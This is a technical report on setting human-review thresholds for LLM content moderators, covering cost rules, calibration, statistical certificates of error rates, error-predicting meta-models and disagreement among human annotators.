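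The tested models are another reason for caution. The six general-purpose LLMs in Safety-Flag have 7 to 32 billion parameters and were already old by late 2026, as were the detectors that Tonneau and colleagues tested in 2024. Newer models may well be better calibrated. The decision models that Du and colleagues took from a November 2026 leaderboard were overconfident by only 0.4 percentage points on average in English, although individual models ranged from 6.4 points underconfident to 5.7 points overconfident. Hu couldn't calculate an ECE or AURC from token probabilities for gpt-5.4-mini because OpenAI's API didn't provide them.

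## Setting the threshold for human review

Once a platform has a calibrated probability for each post, it has to decide which posts to send to reviewers. In selective prediction, a model decides some cases and abstains on the rest. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, traces the optimal rule for choosing which cases the model decides to Chow, whose work predates LLMs. In moderation, the rule depends on the harm from a miss, the harm from a false alarm and the expense of a review.

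### Three costs and two thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules. Leaving it up has an expected cost of $C_{miss}\,p$, because the platform pays for a miss only if the post is a violation. Removing it has an expected cost of $C_{false}(1-p)$. Escalating it costs a flat $C_{review}$, assuming for now that reviewers are always right. The decision risk is the expected cost of the cheaper automatic action, and the platform should escalate when that exceeds the cost of a review:

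$$\min\{C_{miss}\,p,\; C_{false}(1-p)\} > C_{review}$$

Solving for *p* gives a lower and an upper threshold:

$$\frac{C_{review}}{C_{miss}} < p < 1-\frac{C_{review}}{C_{false}}$$

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) sets the cost of a miss at 5, a false alarm at 1 and a review at 0.5. With these costs, the platform leaves a post up if its probability of violating policy is below 0.10, escalates it between 0.10 and 0.50, and removes it above 0.50. A platform with no reviewers would switch from leaving posts up to removing them at 1/6, where both actions have an expected cost of 0.83. That is the highest decision risk any post can have, so a review that cost more than 0.83 would never be worthwhile.

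If "The rats are back on our street" has a 0.667 probability of being a violation, removing it has an expected loss of 0.33. This is less than the loss assigned to a review, so the platform removes the comment. But if that probability comes from a balanced test set and only 8.8% of the posts reaching the LLM are violations, the corrected probability is 0.16. The comment should go to a reviewer, and few posts would benefit more from a review.

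Removing a post that has a 49% chance of being harmless seems harsh, but it follows from setting the cost of a wrongful removal at only twice that of a review. If a wrongful removal costs as much as a miss, the upper threshold rises to 0.90. If the action is closing an account and a mistake costs 50, the threshold rises to 0.99. Yadav describes these costs as a contested value choice, and calibration cannot determine what they should be.

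### Wrong probabilities and wrong reviewers

Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 posts a 0.05 probability of being a violation, but 20% of them are violations. The platform leaves them all up, expecting 500 misses at a total cost of 2,500, but gets 2,000 misses at a cost of 10,000. Reviewing every post would have cost 5,000.

Yadav found a large error in the other direction in a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When the model scored comments from news sites at 0.97 for toxicity, only 49% of raters on average called them toxic. If that share is the true probability, removing such a comment has an expected cost of 0.51, not the 0.03 implied by the score. A review costs about the same, so the error hardly matters under Yadav's costs. If a false alarm cost 5, each removal would cost 2.55 on average, about five times as much as a review.

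The posts with the most uncertain labels are not necessarily the most worth reviewing. At a probability of 0.50, removal and review both cost 0.5, so escalating saves nothing. Escalating saves the most at a probability of 1/6. Yadav ranked comments for review in several ways and measured the average cost across all levels of coverage. Ranking by how close the recalibrated probability was to 0.50 gave an average cost of 0.554, slightly worse than random order at 0.546. Ranking by decision risk gave 0.505, and a perfect ranking would have given 0.417.

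The model's raw confidence did as well as decision risk, at 0.504, but only by coincidence. A raw probability of 0.50 corresponded to about 0.24 after recalibration, fairly close to 1/6. A platform that recalibrated this model but kept escalating the posts nearest 0.50 would therefore make its review queue worse.

Yadav also treats the reviewer's decision as final. If reviewers miss a share $e_m$ of violations and wrongly remove a share $e_f$ of harmless posts, escalating a post really costs

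$$C_{review} + e_m C_{miss}\,p + e_f C_{false}(1-p)$$

The table shows how the thresholds change, with the same error rate for both kinds of mistake.

| Cost of a false alarm | Reviewer error rate | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

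When reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, the two thresholds meet and the platform shouldn't escalate anything. The relevant error rate is the one on escalated posts, which is probably higher than the reviewers' average. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, studied LLMs that could either judge which of two chatbot answers was better or decline to judge. On average, 90.2% of human annotators sided with the majority on pairs the LLMs judged, but only 81.5% did on pairs the LLMs declined, so a single annotator would have differed from the majority on more than 18% of the declined pairs.

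One remedy is to add a second review only where it is likely to help. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a design in which an LLM and a person rate the same post. If they disagree and the LLM is confident enough, the post goes to one or more other people. *READY or Not* points out that the share of cases a system escalates does not show whether the system is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to those cases afterwards.

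### A fixed number of reviewers

Most platforms cannot buy reviews one at a time and have a fixed number of reviewers. They should rank posts by decision risk and escalate those with the highest risk first, until the reviewers have no time left.

Suppose ten reviewers can check 14,400 posts a day, and the 14,400th post in the ranking has a decision risk of 0.7. The platform then uses 0.7 in place of the review price, so it leaves up posts with a violation probability below 0.14 and removes those above 0.30. If another review costs only 0.5, the platform would gain by hiring more reviewers. If the cut-off were 0.3, it would be paying people to check some posts that would cost less to handle automatically.

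Posts arrive continuously, so the platform has to estimate the cut-off from recent traffic and adjust it. A fixed probability threshold would overload reviewers whenever a crisis produced more doubtful posts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies LLMs that pass questions to a limited number of experts, therefore makes the penalty for deferring depend on how busy the experts are. This makes sense for moderation too, because a threat that stays up for six hours awaiting review can do harm that a fixed penalty doesn't include.

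Decision risk also treats all misses as equally bad, but a post that a million people will see deserves more attention than one with ten readers. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should also depend on a mistake's impact, the resources needed to check it and whether a reviewer could do anything about it. In its test, when reviewers could check 20% of the outputs, exposure to wrong answers was nearly the same with this fuller ranking as with a ranking by risk alone. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, which relied on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix. The simpler ranking seems a reasonable place to start, with each miss weighted by the expected audience.

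### Measuring the model and its reviewers together

Before LLM moderators existed, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed ways to measure a classifier and its reviewers as one system. They assume that reviewers can check a share *α* of all comments and never make mistakes. Review efficiency, RE, is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. The accuracy of the combined system is then

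$$\text{Acc}_{combined}(\alpha) = \text{Acc}_{model} + \alpha \times \text{RE}(\alpha)$$

Hu's results for LLMs allow the same calculation when reviewers check the half of items on which the model is least confident. Gemma-2-9B on its own is right on 82.7% of items and has a review efficiency of 0.26, so the combined accuracy is 95.8%. OLMo-2-7B has a higher review efficiency, 0.40, but a combined accuracy of only 87.7%. Reviewers find more mistakes with OLMo because it makes more, so review efficiency is a poor way to choose between models. If reviewers were wrong on 10% of the items they checked, Gemma's combined accuracy would drop to 90.8%.

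Kivlichan and colleagues used this approach to compare two review orders. In toxicity-based review, people check the comments with the highest probability of being toxic. In uncertainty-based review, they check those whose probability is nearest 0.50. The researchers trained versions of BERT, a language model much smaller than current LLMs, on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and about a million comments from news sites. Reviewers could check between 0.1% and 20% of the test comments.

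The model and reviewers together performed better with uncertainty-based review at every review capacity. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review order helped more than any change of model. It raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, but raised the combined AUROC (the chance that the system ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one) by only about 0.01. Kivlichan and colleagues found that the Brier score, a standard calibration measure, was a poor guide to how well a model worked with reviewers.

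Toxicity-based review was more efficient at high review capacities. The models produced more false positives than false negatives, so checking enough of the flagged comments eventually uncovered more mistakes than checking the most uncertain ones. This happened at a lower capacity on the news comments, where toxicity was rarer. Even at these capacities, the combined AUROC remained higher with uncertainty-based review.

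The cost rule determines which review order is right. If misses and false alarms are weighted equally, decision risk is highest at a violation probability of 0.50, and the platform should use uncertainty-based review. If only people may remove posts, the model's only automatic action is to leave a post up, so the decision risk is $C_{miss}\,p$. The platform should then use toxicity-based review, which starts with the posts most likely to be violations. Neither order suits a platform that removes some posts automatically and weights misses five times as heavily as false alarms, because its decision risk peaks at 1/6.

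Researchers who test LLMs usually report the error rate on the decisions that stay automated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents ResponseGuard, a guard model that labels text and images without reasoning first. When it passed on the half of its decisions it was least confident in, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. On images alone, it was still 8.4%. The paper also tested a guard that reasons before it answers. Nearly all of its scores were close to 0 or 1, so no threshold could give a very low false-alarm rate.

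*CorrectGuard* (2026) used a separate model to estimate whether a guard's decisions were correct. If a platform accepted a 10% error rate, about 36% of Qwen3Guard's decisions could go without human review. The platform could hardly review the other 64%, and with a 1% limit it could automate far fewer decisions.

A better confidence score won't always improve such results. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists five reasons a model falls short of perfect selective prediction: noisy labels, a model too weak for the task, poor error ranking, too little data, and differences between testing and deployment. Only the third is a fault in the score's ranking. The paper also warns that a system can escalate some groups' cases more often than others', so a platform should compare escalation rates as well as errors across groups.

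### What a guarantee promises

A platform could label a few hundred decisions and choose the lowest confidence threshold that keeps errors among them below its limit. Jung and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-turbo judging summaries and a limit of 10% disagreement with people. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chosen threshold kept disagreement on new items within the limit only 47.5% of the time. A threshold of 0.90, which would meet the limit if the model's confidence were calibrated, did so 42% of the time.

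Their own method adds a safety margin:

1. People label a random sample of items, and the platform records the model's decision and confidence for each one. Jung and colleagues used 500 items in their main tests.
2. The platform starts with a strict threshold and counts the decisions above it, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
3. It finds the highest true error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would still occur with a probability of at least *δ*. This is the upper bound.
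4. If the bound is within the limit, the platform lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the test. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

The method guarantees, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, that the selective risk stays within the limit. With *δ* at 0.1, the risk stayed within the limit in 90.8% of the splits. The extra reliability lowered coverage only slightly, from 57.7% without a margin to 55.7%. The platform doesn't need to correct for testing many thresholds, because it tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. But the first threshold must have enough decisions above it, because even with ten decisions and no errors, the upper bound on the selective risk is 21%.

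The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but then few decisions qualify. To raise coverage, Jung and colleagues had each LLM imitate several annotators and averaged the results. They also passed difficult items from small models to larger ones before leaving them undecided. On chatbot answers, with a target of 80% agreement, this covered 77.6% of items at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 alone. A platform could likewise try a stronger LLM before asking a person.

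Conformal methods make a different promise. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, let a model decline questions it would probably get wrong. If the model answers *k* of *n* calibration questions wrongly at some threshold, the threshold is acceptable when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 counts the next question as another error. Here *k*/*n* is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If a platform used this method with a 1% limit and automated 20% of its decisions, up to 5% of the automated decisions could be wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so a platform with an unlucky sample could exceed the limit. In the same paper, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that hold with high probability.

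Both methods assume that new posts resemble the calibration sample, so neither method's guarantee holds if the content changes. For conformal methods, this assumption is called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration items and the new item is equally likely.

In 2026, researchers applied such guarantees to tasks close to moderation. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, limited false alarms in phishing detection. They scored 2,000 legitimate emails, then compared each new email with them:

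$$p_{conf} = \frac{1 + \text{number of legitimate emails with at least this score}}{2{,}001}$$

At most 1% of legitimate emails will have a value of 0.01 or less. A platform can set thresholds on this value to decide how to handle each email. Bista and colleagues clear emails above 0.10, block those at 0.005 or below, and send the rest to analysts or specialists. A platform can't put the value into the cost rule, though, because it isn't the probability that an email is phishing.

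With Claude Sonnet 4 and a 1% limit on false alarms, an ordinary threshold produced 4.0% false alarms, while the conformal threshold produced 0.8%. The share of phishing and spam caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o it fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, largely because the model returned only ten different scores, with no suitable cut-off between them. Averaging three randomized runs gave 105 different scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%.

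*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that return no score. The method generates a set of prompts, measures how many attacks on an AI system get through with each one, and computes an upper bound on missed attacks for each prompt. Among the prompts whose bound is within a set limit, it selects the one that lets through the most harmless requests. If no prompt qualifies, it returns nothing. On four datasets, covering attacks such as hidden instructions and attempts to extract private information, the selected prompts stayed within the limit on new items.

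| Method | What stays within the limit | How firm the promise is | Fewest labels for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Errors among automated decisions | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 95% | 299 automated decisions |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Automated errors as a share of all items | Holds on average | 99 items |
| Bista and colleagues | False alarms among harmless items | Holds on average | 99 harmless items |
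| Jawad and colleagues | Misses among violations | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 95% | 299 violations, for one prompt |

The last column assumes no errors in the sample. Testing more prompts requires more labels, because one of the prompts may pass by luck. With 20 prompts, the sample needs 597 violations instead of 299.

### How many labels a certificate takes

If a platform checks 299 randomly chosen automated decisions and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the moderator's error rate is below 1%. If the error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* decisions would be $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. To allow for one error, the sample needs 473 decisions, and to allow for two, it needs 628. The platform has to choose the sample size in advance, because it would overstate its confidence if it kept checking more decisions until the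 moderator passed.

A moderator that meets the standard can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 decisions without an error. With 2,000 labels, the platform can allow 12 errors, and the same moderator passes about 79% of the time.

A certificate covers only the mix of content in its sample, so each combination of category and language needs its own. A platform with ten categories and 20 languages therefore needs 200 certificates, which take at least 59,800 labels. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could produce them in about 42 working days, or three reviewers could each label every post in the same time. A large company can afford that. But if the platform wants 95% confidence that all 200 certificates are correct, each needs 826 decisions without an error, for a total of 165,200.

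These certificates don't limit misses, since a moderator that leaves everything up can get one when fewer than 1% of posts are violations. To certify that a moderator misses fewer than 1% of violations, the platform must test it on 299 violations and find no misses. At a prevalence of 0.7%, the platform would have to label about 43,000 random posts to find that many violations. The models in Hu's main table would probably fail unless they sent many more posts to reviewers, since the best of them missed 7.5% of harmful items. A 10% limit is more realistic and requires only 29 violations with no misses.

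A platform that wants to limit both misses and false alarms has to test its classifier separately on violations and harmless posts. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) treats leaving some cases undecided as the tradeoff for controlling both errors. In moderation, stricter limits therefore leave a wider range of scores for human review, and the platform may not have enough reviewers to handle those posts.

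Small languages are the hardest to certify because a rare category in one of them may go months without producing 299 automated decisions. The platform can combine languages to get enough labels, but the certificate then covers only their average error rate. For example, the doubled error rate that Du and colleagues found in Tamil would barely change the average in a combined sample with few Tamil posts. Until the platform has enough Tamil labels, it has to send those posts to human reviewers or automate them without a certificate.

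## Training a second model to predict the moderator's errors

If a confidence score ranks errors poorly, no threshold can give both high coverage and a low error rate. A platform can try to build a better score by combining several weak ones. It collects past decisions that people have checked, then trains a second, much smaller model to predict from these scores whether the moderator was right. Bachar and colleagues built such a system for content moderation and call the second model a meta-model.

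### What the second model learns from

The moderator answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", and states its confidence. From this single call, software computes three families of features:

- **Token probabilities**: the highest label probability, the margin, the entropy and several variants of each.
- **Stated confidence**: a number, rounded to a multiple of five, and one of five bands.
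- **Inconclusive flags**: one for missing evidence and one for a gap in the policy.

If the moderator's answer is inconclusive, Bachar and colleagues ask again and allow only yes or no. They use this second answer to judge whether the moderator was right, but keep the flag marking the first answer as inconclusive as a feature for the second model.

The meta-model is a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights. Let $f_i$ be the features of decision *i*, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the moderator was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize

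$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bigl(z_i-(w\cdot f_i+b)\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The penalty, whose strength is *λ*, matters because many of the features carry nearly the same information. Without it, training could give the entropy a huge positive weight and the margin a huge negative one, and the resulting model would work only on the training data. A calibration step then turns the model's output into a probability that the moderator is right.

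Classifying missing evidence as aleatoric is doubtful, since a platform can often fetch it. The label doesn't affect the meta-model, which learns from the data how often flagged decisions are wrong, but sending all such cases to senior reviewers could mean paying experts to make up for a fault in the pipeline. For "The rats are back on our street", running the moderator again with the photograph attached would probably settle the question for a fraction of a cent.

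### Gains on text, mixed results on video

The text test uses OpenAI's 2022 moderation set of 1,680 English texts and treats each text-category pair as a separate decision. The video test uses 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, in three categories: death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content. Bachar and colleagues discarded some of the correct decisions to make errors less rare, then trained on about 3,500 text decisions and 800 video decisions. The text test set has about 900 decisions, including 135 errors, and the video test set has about 300, including 45 errors.

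The table compares the meta-model's AUROC with that of the best single score (highest label probability, margin or entropy). Two models have no text results because one produced output that was hard to parse and the other needed too much computing power.

| Moderator | Text, best single score | Text, meta-model | Video, best single score | Video, meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 83.6% | 93.5% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
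| gpt-4o | 90.5% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 91.1% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 82.2% | 87.6% | 75.2% | 68.3% |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 85.7% | 89.8% | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | 82.8% | 86.3% | 62.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 92.1% | 74.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | – | – | 70.8% | 70.7% |

On text, the meta-model ranks errors better than the single scores do for all seven moderators. The largest gain is for gpt-4o-mini, from 83.55% to 93.46%, but gpt-4o gains almost nothing. The meta-model seems to help most where the single scores were weak.

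On video, the meta-model has a lower AUROC than the best single score for six of the nine models. Five of those gaps are under one percentage point, too small to mean much when the test set has only 45 errors. The sixth, seven points for gemini-2.5-flash-lite, is harder to dismiss. Bachar and colleagues write that the meta-model "consistently exceeds" the single scores, which is true of AUROC on text but not on video.

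To see which features matter, they retrained the meta-model with one family of features removed at a time. On text, removing the token probabilities raised costs most for most moderators. Removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5–15%, so a poorly calibrated score can still add information to a better one. The inconclusive flags helped the two Flash-Lite models most, even though moderators gave inconclusive answers in fewer than 5% of cases. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities, so a platform that moderates with it would have to do without the most useful family.

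### The cost savings

Bachar and colleagues report that the meta-model cut the cost of moderating the text test set with gpt-4o-mini to $38, compared with $132 for the best single score and $127 for trusting every decision. They calculate the cost as

$$C_{error}\times\text{missed}+(C_{review}-C_{error})\times\text{caught}+C_{review}\times\text{unneeded}$$

Here "missed" errors are wrong decisions the system automated, "caught" errors are wrong decisions it escalated, and "unneeded" reviews are escalations of correct decisions.

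This formula counts each saving twice. Always trusting the model costs $127 for 135 errors, or $0.94 per error, and a review costs 64% of that, or $0.60. When the system catches an error, the platform therefore pays $0.60 instead of $0.94 and saves $0.34. But the formula removes the full $0.94 because the error is no longer missed, then subtracts the $0.34 saving as well, so the total falls by $1.28 instead of $0.34.

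Bachar and colleagues describe the result as a cost relative to always trusting the model. In that case the formula should leave out the missed errors, which happen either way. If it is meant to be a total, it should charge $0.60 for a caught error. The usual total is

$$C_{error}\times\text{missed}+C_{review}\times(\text{caught}+\text{unneeded})$$

The paper doesn't list the number of caught errors, but it can be calculated from the cost and the number of escalations. The error counts and the last column below were calculated this way and are not results from the paper.

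| Method, gpt-4o-mini on text | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors missed | Cost in the paper | Usual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | 135 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single score (margin) | 331 | 103 | 32 | $132 | $229 |
| Meta-model | 148 | 95 | 40 | $38 | $127 |

The 71% saving over the best single score shrinks to about 45%, and the saving over trusting every decision disappears. In an earlier preprint, Bachar and colleagues reported 150 errors instead of 135, but the same costs. With 150 errors, the totals are about $123 for the meta-model and $219 for the margin, so the meta-model saves at most about 3% over trusting every decision.

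At these prices, escalation is worth its cost only if at least 64% of the escalated decisions are wrong. For gpt-4o-mini, 95 of 148 are wrong, or 64%, so the meta-model just breaks even. The share is lower for the other six text moderators, and the same recalculation gives totals of $133 to $170, more than the $127 cost of trusting every decision. On video, no moderator's total is clearly below the $42 cost of trusting every decision.

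Part of the problem is that Bachar and colleagues also used the formula to choose their thresholds. The formula counts savings twice, so it makes escalation look worthwhile once a decision's chance of being wrong passes 32%, when the correct figure is 64%. With a corrected formula, the meta-model would escalate fewer decisions and might save a little.

A review that costs two-thirds as much as an error is also expensive. If it cost a tenth as much, as in Yadav's example where the error is a missed violation, the total cost for gpt-4o-mini would equal that of 55 errors with the meta-model, 65 with the margin, and 135 with every decision trusted, so both methods would be worth using. Below about 5%, the margin would be cheaper than the meta-model at these thresholds, because it catches eight more errors and the extra reviews add little cost. The meta-model catches nearly as many errors as the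 margin with less than half the reviews, which is most valuable to a platform short of reviewers.

The preprint includes a table meant to show that the results hold at other review prices. For gpt-4o-mini on text, it lists a cost of 78 when a review costs 40% of an error, 38 at 64% and 178 at 90%. These figures can't be right, because the number of escalations stays at 148 and a higher review price can therefore only raise the total, even under the paper's own formula. The 38 seems to be the dollar figure from the main results, while the other numbers are in units of the cost of one error. Those two are also inconsistent with each other, because going from 40% to 90% should add 74, not 100. The published version omits the table but still says that the conclusions hold across this range.

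### Error predictors outside moderation

CorrectGuard also uses a second model to predict a guard model's errors, but most work on supervised error prediction deals with factual questions. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether an LLM's answer was correct. They compared three levels of access to the LLM: token probabilities alone, token probabilities plus internal states, and no access. With no access, a second, open-weight LLM reads the question and the answer, and the predictor uses that LLM's internal states.

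The multiple-choice test is the closest to moderation. With token probabilities alone, training raised the AUROC for Gemma-7B from 0.742 (the best single score) to 0.776, but barely raised it for two Llama models. Adding internal states raised it further, to 0.833 for Gemma and from 0.793 to 0.830 for Llama-3-8B. The version with access only to the model's text output beat the best single score for two of the three models. A platform whose API returns only text could therefore run a small open-weight model alongside it and train a predictor on the small model's internal states.

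The second model doesn't need special knowledge of the first. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found that Llama3-70B was no better at predicting its own mistakes than Qwen2.5-72B was at predicting them. They then trained Qwen3-8B on answers from eight LLMs, each marked right or wrong. It achieved an AUROC of 0.876 on a ninth model, Phi-3-mini, whose answers weren't in its training data, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

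Xiao and colleagues' predictor transferred less well to new questions than to new models. When they moved it from exam questions to trivia, it still ranked errors as well as one trained on trivia, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia data, or roughly 700 answers, reduced its ECE to 0.031.

Predictors based on internal states can lose much more on unfamiliar data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They scored each from 0, for a random ranking of answers, to 1, for a perfect one. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the best probes scored 0.63 on familiar data, slightly better than using the answer's probability, which needs no training and scored 0.57. On a different task, no trained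 method scored above 0.35. Across two LLMs, 11 trained methods and four kinds of unfamiliar data, only one of the 88 results beat the answer's probability, by 0.02.

Liu, Pan and colleagues were more optimistic because their predictors usually still beat the single scores on a new dataset. They gave their predictors token probabilities as well as internal states, which may explain some of the difference. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 feature sets and found that several based on probabilities held up better on new data than raw internal states did, though all of them lost accuracy.

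This is mildly encouraging for Bachar and colleagues' meta-model, which relies mainly on token probabilities. However, they didn't test whether it transfers. They discuss generalization by comparing its results on text and video, but they didn't train it on one and test it on the other.

### Labels and retraining

A meta-model adds almost nothing to the price of a moderation call, but its training data takes hours of human review. Srey and colleagues got useful error ranking from about 128 to 256 labelled answers, and linear probes did about as well as more complex ones when the features were good. Moderation takes more labelling than those numbers suggest, because the training data has to include enough errors. If the moderator was wrong on 15% of Bachar and colleagues' 800 training videos, as it was on their test set, the meta-model learned from about 120 errors. A platform whose moderator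 is wrong 4% of the time would have to check about 3,000 random decisions to find that many, which would take one reviewer about 17 hours at 20 seconds each. At an error rate of 1%, it would take 12,000 decisions and 67 hours.

Labels from the ordinary review queue can't replace this sample because the queue contains the posts that the existing score marked as doubtful. A meta-model trained on those labels would learn little about confident mistakes, which are the ones a platform most needs it to find.

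The platform also has to recheck the meta-model whenever it changes the moderator, because a label probability of 0.9 from the new model may correspond to a different chance of error. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that a predictor trained on several moderators would need less retraining, although nobody seems to have tried this on moderation decisions.

A policy change can make the old labels wrong. Suppose the rule against comparing ethnic groups to animals is extended to protect newcomers to a street. Past decisions to leave up comments like the one about rats would now be errors, but a meta-model trained on the old labels would still predict that they were correct. Staff can rewrite the moderator's prompt in minutes, but they can't retrain the meta-model until people have labeled decisions under the new rule. Until then, the platform could use the label-token probability with a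 stricter threshold and send more posts to reviewers, whose decisions would supply some of the new labels.

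## When human reviewers disagree about the right answer

Error rates, calibration and trained error predictors all depend on human labels, and reviewers disagree about some posts. Satire may repeat a hateful claim to mock it, so a reader who misses the joke sees only the claim. A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group now use among themselves. Whether it is hostile depends on who is speaking to whom, which the text may not reveal. Coded language looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know its hostile meaning.

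More information doesn't resolve every disagreement. Even if the comment "The rats are back on our street" appears above a photograph of a family new to the street, reviewers could still disagree about whether it attacks the family's ethnicity or is a crude complaint about noisy neighbours.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain such disagreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of offensive-language datasets, found that posts with low agreement among raters still helped to train classifiers. They wouldn't have helped if the raters had answered at random.

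### Who calls a post toxic

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their own beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while those who considered hate speech more harmful rated them as more racist (0.53). The raters' race mattered less. Black participants gave these posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants 3.59.

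In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters gave higher racism scores to posts in African American English, especially those containing a reclaimed slur. Black and white raters did not differ in how they rated African American English, which surprised the researchers. Matching reviewers to writers by race therefore probably won't solve the problem on its own.

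A majority label depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 70% of one group would flag a post, but only 30% of another would. A majority of three random raters would flag it 78% of the time if they came from the first group and 22% of the time if they came from the second.

Classifiers can reflect the views of some raters more than others. Sap and colleagues compared raters' judgments with scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

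They asked for personal impressions, whereas a platform asks reviewers to apply a rule. A rule should reduce disagreement but won't remove it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, notes that low agreement is common in labelling German hate speech, even under detailed guidelines. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) proposes fixed criteria that treat intent and aggression separately, but acknowledges that outsiders may still misread language a community uses among its own members, which better instructions can't easily fix.

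### Three meanings of "error"

Suppose an LLM moderator labels 100 posts "violation" with a confidence of 1, and 60% of raters agree with it on each post. It always matches the majority, so its ECE against the majority label is 0. It agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time, so its ECE against the distribution of raters is 0.4. If the policy team then rules that the written policy forbids 70 of the 100 posts, the moderator's ECE against the policy is 0.3. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar 60/40 split to argue that calibration and predicting disagreement are separate abilities.

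For removals, the written policy seems the best standard, because it is the rule the platform has given its users. The distribution of raters' labels helps identify posts where that rule is unclear or unpopular, but it is a poor standard for the decision itself because it includes the judgments of people whose prejudices the policy may be meant to override. The majority label is the easiest to collect, but it hides the difference between a 60/40 split and unanimous agreement.

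Majority labels also make an audit harder to pass. If 60% of all raters would flag a post, a panel of three random raters flags it by majority only 65% of the time. A moderator that always sided with the overall majority would therefore be marked wrong on 35% of such posts. The smallest audit that can certify a 1% error rate requires 299 posts without an error, and the moderator would almost certainly not manage that on posts like these. For contested posts, the platform should audit against rulings from its policy team, with written reasons.

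### Predicting how raters will split

LLMs often agree with people on average. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.85 between LLM labels and combined human labels of offensiveness, depending on the model and dataset. But a model can match the average without predicting which items raters disagree about.

Ni and colleagues tested this second ability by giving LLMs the original annotation guidelines and asking what share of annotators would say yes. The models had 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the tasks included finding hate speech on the social network Gab. On a random sample of Gab posts, the best LLM's predicted disagreement had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual disagreement, compared with 0.55 for DeBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on repeated human labels.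 On the most divided Gab posts, the best LLM's predicted share was off by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 25 for the small models.

Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse where people disagreed most. They beat comparable chat models in only 18% of the matched comparisons. The researchers read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model V3 gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's response relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guideline the same way, while V3's took the annotators' different backgrounds into account. This assumption makes R1 worse at finding contested posts, but it may help a moderator that must follow a written policy.

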